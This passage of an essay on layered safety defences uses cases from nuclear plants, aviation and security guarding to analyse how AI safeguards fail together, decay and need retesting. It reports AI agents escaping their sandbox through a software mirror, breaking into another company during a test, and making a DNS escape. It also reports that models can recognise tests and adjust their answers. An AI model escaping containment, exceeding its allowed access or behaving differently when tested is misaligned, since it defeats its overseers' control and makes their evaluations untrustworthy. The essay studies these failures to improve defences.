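| Case | Safeguards lost together | What they shared | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, Units 1 to 4 | Generators, seawater pumps, many of the batteries | Place: low ground beside the sea | One generator, at Unit 6 |
| Fukushima, cooling and instruments | Pumps and control-room displays | Electrical power | Some equipment that ran on batteries, for a time |
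| Flight 232 | Three hydraulic systems | Place: the tail, near one engine | Thrust from the wing engines |
| Stolen or published weights | Filters, account checks, monitoring | A common service: the developer's own servers | Gaps in the model's knowledge; outside controls |
| ExploitGym, before the test | Classifiers, system prompts, auto-review | A decision to switch them off | Isolation and security monitoring |
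| ExploitGym, during the test | Isolation from the internet and between agents | A common service and, at first, a shared credential | Hugging Face's own detection |

Nearly all of these losses happened because the safeguards shared power, a location, credentials or a service, or because someone decided to switch them off. Asking the five questions about a pair of safeguards would have revealed most of these causes. The question about infrastructure covers power and common services, and the question about who can switch both safeguards off covers credentials and the decision to switch them off.

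The five questions don't cover location. An engineer could have answered "no" to all of them for the DC-10's three hydraulic systems, which had separate fluid and separate pumps. The list needs a sixth question about whether one fire, flood or explosion could reach both safeguards. Answering it requires checking where the lines physically run, because a diagram of how the parts connect shows three separate lines however close together they are.

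## Whether the remaining safeguards still work

The argument for layered protection holds only if the safeguards an attack leaves alone were already working. A backup can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because it looks much like a working one until somebody needs it. For example, an engineer who inspects the hydraulic lines in a DC-10's tail will see that they run too close together, but may not see that a backup pump on one of them seized last month.

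### Decay under cost pressure

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that layered defences tend to decay because managers want lower costs and staff want to do their jobs with less effort. Everybody makes small adjustments, such as skipping a check that never finds anything, and together these move the organisation towards the edge of safe operation.

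With only one safeguard, someone who acted unsafely would soon find out. Drivers in heavy traffic make few serious mistakes, partly because they notice each slip at once and correct it. But a technician who leaves a backup valve closed notices nothing, because the main valve still works. The backup valve stays closed, and other mistakes accumulate. Eventually an ordinary event sets off an accident that the remaining defences can't stop. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, removing one "root cause" in this situation only means that another will set off the accident later.

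One of Rasmussen's examples was the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate leaked from a tank in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to cool the tank, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, the scrubber was on standby, and the flare couldn't work because workers had disconnected part of its pipe. The plant had kept running in this condition, and nothing had gone wrong until the leak.

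A weakness of this evidence is that anyone who looks for decay after a disaster will probably find some, and nobody has counted the plants that kept their defences in order under the same pressure. Airlines have cut costs for decades while their accident rate has fallen. They inspect backups on a fixed schedule and follow rules about which equipment an aircraft may fly without. So decay is a tendency that organisations can resist, as Rasmussen also thought. He proposed making the limits of safe operation visible and helping people develop the skill to work near them.

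AI developers are under the same sort of pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. After a year without incidents, it would be tempting to save that computing power by cutting the monitoring, and the cut would have no visible effect at first.

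### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might make the plants less secure.

An added guard can cause a common-mode failure, one that defeats the other guards too, because he knows the patrols and may carry the keys. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a force of fifty has about a 5% chance. Guards have turned on the people they protect, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

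People may also leave the work to others. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like somebody having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 84%, so having four more people makes help no more likely.

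Finally, people who feel better protected may take greater risks. The space shuttle's booster joints had two rubber seals, one behind the other. Hot gas had damaged the first seal on earlier flights, but managers kept approving launches, partly because there was a second seal. On a cold morning in January 1986, neither seal held, and Challenger broke up.

The design writer Don Norman agreed with Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), writing that many attempts to improve security, by experts as well as amateurs, actually weaken it. Matthew Bunn gave the best reply in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted the problem and added to it, suggesting for example that guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. But he thought these arguments showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't rule out a substantial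 benefit from more guards, as Sagan himself acknowledged.

Bunn's reply seems right, because the harm these effects do depends on how people arrange the work. A site can vet its guards, require two of them to open a door, and make one named person responsible for each alarm. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions will probably read them less carefully if a green tick shows that a filter has already passed them, so a developer could leave out the tick.

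### The arithmetic of silent failure

Suppose a safeguard fails unnoticed once a year on average, and a technician checks it every six months and repairs it at once if necessary. It has a 39% chance of failing between one check and the next. When it does, it stays broken for slightly more than half of that time on average, so it is down about 21% of the time. If λ is the number of failures a year and *T* is the number of years between checks, then:

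share of time down = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

With monthly checks, the safeguard is broken about 4% of the time. For short intervals this fraction is roughly λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between checks, so halving T roughly halves the time the safeguard spends broken.

Now take a company that believes it has three such safeguards. If they fail independently and the company checks them on unrelated dates, this is what it really has:

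| Safeguards working | Checked every six months | Checked monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 49% of the time | 88% |
| Two | 40% | 11% |
| One | 11% | 0.5% |
| None | 1% | 0.007% |

If the company checks its safeguards twice a year, all three work only about half of the time. For 11% of the time just one works, so bypassing that one would cause a total loss, even though staff would say that the other two still worked.

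The dates of the checks matter too. If the company checks all three safeguards on the same day, all three are down at once 1.8% of the time, because they are all most likely to be broken in the same period, just before the next check. Spacing the checks two months apart cuts this to 0.7% without extra work.

Software ought to do much better than this. A program can send a harmless test message through a filter every hour and raise an alarm if the filter lets it pass, which would limit the time a failure goes unnoticed to about half an hour a year in this example. The test has to check that the filter actually blocks the message, since a filter that is running may not be blocking anything. Even then, it won't reveal that attackers have found a new way past the filter. A safeguard that fails closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does, largely avoids unnoticed failures because work stops and people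 complain.

### Safeguards that get in each other's way

In October 1966 part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor, near Detroit, melted because of a safety feature. The designers had fixed zirconium plates below the core to keep any melted fuel from collecting dangerously at the bottom. One plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant to some of the fuel.

AI safeguards can interfere with each other in similar ways. In July 2026, commercial providers' filters blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack on their company, which slowed the analysis. Artifactory let OpenAI's agents install software without direct access to the internet, but the agents escaped through it.

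More safeguards also mean more faults to find. Ten safeguards that each fail silently once a year will produce about ten hidden failures a year, and each repair creates another opportunity for someone to enter a wrong setting.

Whether an extra safeguard is worth this trouble depends on how good the system already is. Suppose 1 attack in 10 gets through and causes harm, and a new safeguard would stop nine-tenths of those. It would lower the success rate by nine percentage points, so it could have quite serious faults and still be worth adding. If only 1 attack in 1,000 gets through, the same safeguard would lower the rate by at most 0.09 points, and a flaw that let one extra attack in 1,000 succeed would more than cancel the benefit.

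### Attacking one safeguard at a time

Testers learn little about a backup from ordinary testing, because the first safeguard stops most attacks before they reach it. To find out whether a safeguard is sufficient on its own, they have to remove the others, or assume that they have failed, and then attack it. They repeat this for each control dimension and each route.

With the customer-records agent, the testers could replace the model with one that follows every instruction and switch off the input filter. That would leave only the network allowlist and the human approver, and the testers would find within minutes that the agent can still send records out by file upload. They could then restore the original model and the filter, and repeat the test with the administrator's password to learn which safeguards still work after a credential is stolen.

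These tests are dangerous because they create the partial loss they are meant to study. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with three safeguards switched off. A company should therefore test a copy of the system that holds invented records, on a network with no outside connection, and confirm that the network is isolated before switching off any safeguards.

In early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published guidance that covers much of the preparation. Under this guidance, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, plan them, collect evidence that they are good enough, arrange to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion. Writing down the attackers and the harm first is useful because a developer could otherwise dismiss a bad result by deciding that nobody would have tried that attack. The institute also tests safeguards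 itself. OpenAI has given it custom configurations of the protections against biological misuse. Such configurations let an outsider attack one part while others are off.

The parts of a system need to be tested together as well as separately. Kim and colleagues argue that defences on single components can't by themselves handle the way language models and ordinary software combine in an agent. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers couldn't use because of other protections. The testers got around those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

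Nuclear sites use mock attacks to test all their safeguards together. In 1997 a US Army Special Forces team attacked a site at Los Alamos National Laboratory and "stole" enough material for a nuclear explosion, according to POGO's *Time to Downsize America's Bloated Nuclear Weapons Complex*. The exercise required them to take more uranium than one person could carry, so they brought a garden cart. Inspecting the fences one by one probably wouldn't have shown that attackers could do this. POGO campaigns against waste and poor security in government, so its account isn't neutral.

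### Testing again when the attacker improves

Each US nuclear plant had one of these mock attacks about every eight years before the September 11 attacks and about every three years afterwards, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Suppose a plant's guard force develops a serious weakness once in ten years on average, and only a mock attack reveals it. By the formula for silent failure, the weakness is present roughly 31% of the time under the old schedule and 14% under the new one.

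Three years between tests would be far too long for AI safeguards. AISI's results on simulated networks changed noticeably between April and May 2026, so a safeguard that passed its test in April may have faced a stronger attacker a month later. A developer should repeat the tests whenever the model improves, the agent gets a new tool or attackers learn a new method.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it continuously attacks its own containment. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that this red-teaming found ways out before frontier training resumed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines also call for attacks on every service that a model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of web pages,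 and Artifactory was that kind of service.

OpenAI replayed a recording of the July attack to support its claim that its new monitoring would have caught it in time. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The replay is a fair test of whether the monitors detect that attack, but agents in a recording can't change their behaviour in response to being monitored.

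The company's own accounts describe the tests in some detail, but they don't show how hard the red team tried or which weaknesses it missed. Scores for rival products have the same limitation. TechRadar's contributor found that nearly all the scores in the sandbox rating he recommends were based on documentation, not hands-on tests, and that none measures how quickly an anomaly reaches a human.

### What a clean record proves

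Suppose testers attack a safeguard *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
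| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 tests to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. If those were a random sample of the attacks that matter, up to 0.2% of such attacks could still be universal jailbreaks. If the rate were that high, an attacker who tried 1,000 different attacks would have an 86% chance of finding one. The real rate may be far lower, but 1,500 tests are too few to show that.

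Multiplying two safeguards' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently, and separate tests of each safeguard provide no evidence of that. Suppose testers run 300 clean tests on each safeguard and bound each failure rate at 1%. Multiplying those bounds gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 tests, whereas establishing that figure directly would take 30,000. But if both safeguards fail on the same 1% of attacks, the true figure is 1 in 100.

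The tests also have to be independent. If a program produces 30,000 prompts by rewording 30 attacks, and the rewordings make no difference, the testers have effectively run only 30 tests and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Testing a safeguard against 30,000 different attacks doesn't show whether it would stop one unlike all of them. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that fixed tests cover only known risks, and that models can recognise a test and adjust their answers. It is encouraging when determined auditors find nothing, but OpenAI added that the results of its adversarial audits depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

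### Safety cases

Test results need an argument, such as a *safety case*, to connect them to a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for layered protection would list the routes to each harm and the attacks considered realistic. For each attack, it would name the safeguard expected to survive and give the evidence that this safeguard works alone and in time, with the date of the last test.

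In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its work. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it harder to argue for the safety of AI than for that of aircraft or reactors. Its guidelines cover this kind of training but not the use of a finished model.

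OpenAI has since proposed a wider rule requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, since it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Under such a rule, companies would retest safeguards when increased capability makes the old tests unreliable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rule.

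A safety case can easily become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company writing a safety case for its own product has at least as strong a reason to assume the product is safe.

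Outside assessors can help check whether safeguards still work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors began work with OpenAI in November. Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The fourth claim supports the third, because if monitors can't detect subversion, not having seen any is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

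The blogger thezvi welcomes the assessments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is a serious gap if Rasmussen was right that people tend to stop following a practice long before anyone rewrites it.

### After a partial loss

A partial loss is urgent even if no harm has followed, because one more failure may be enough to cause it. If only one safeguard is left and it also fails once a year on average, the chance that it fails during the repair is 0.3% for a repair that takes a day, 1.9% for a week, and about 8% for a month. Those figures cover only accidental failures. An attacker who hears about the gap will try to use it before the repair is finished, so a repair deadline based on accident rates would be too late.

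Operating rules for US reactors set repair deadlines in advance, and a plant that misses one must shut down. A plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators typically has 72 hours to repair it, but if it loses both, it has two hours to restore one. Because the deadlines are already set, staff don't have to argue for an expensive shutdown when the equipment fails.

A company with an AI agent could likewise allow, say, a week for repairs while two tested safeguards remain on a route, and a few hours if only one remains. With only one left, the company should also reduce what the agent can reach until the repair is done. For the customer-records agent, that could mean turning off uploads and leaving e-mail running.

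In August, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for responders to establish that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. Otherwise, it expects them to pause the activity. On 20 September its monitors caught the DNS escape within minutes, but the run didn't stop until two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the responders exceeded the limit by about two hours. Control Room's ability to stop a run within 35 seconds wouldn't have helped much, since the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the run.

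OpenAI's next step was closer to the nuclear rule. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added blocks at two independent layers. This was expensive, and OpenAI complains that it makes such choices without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that expects its competitors to keep training will find it harder to pause next time.

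Testers should attack a repaired safeguard again before anyone relies on it. Agents reached the internet through OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory the day after its tests resumed.
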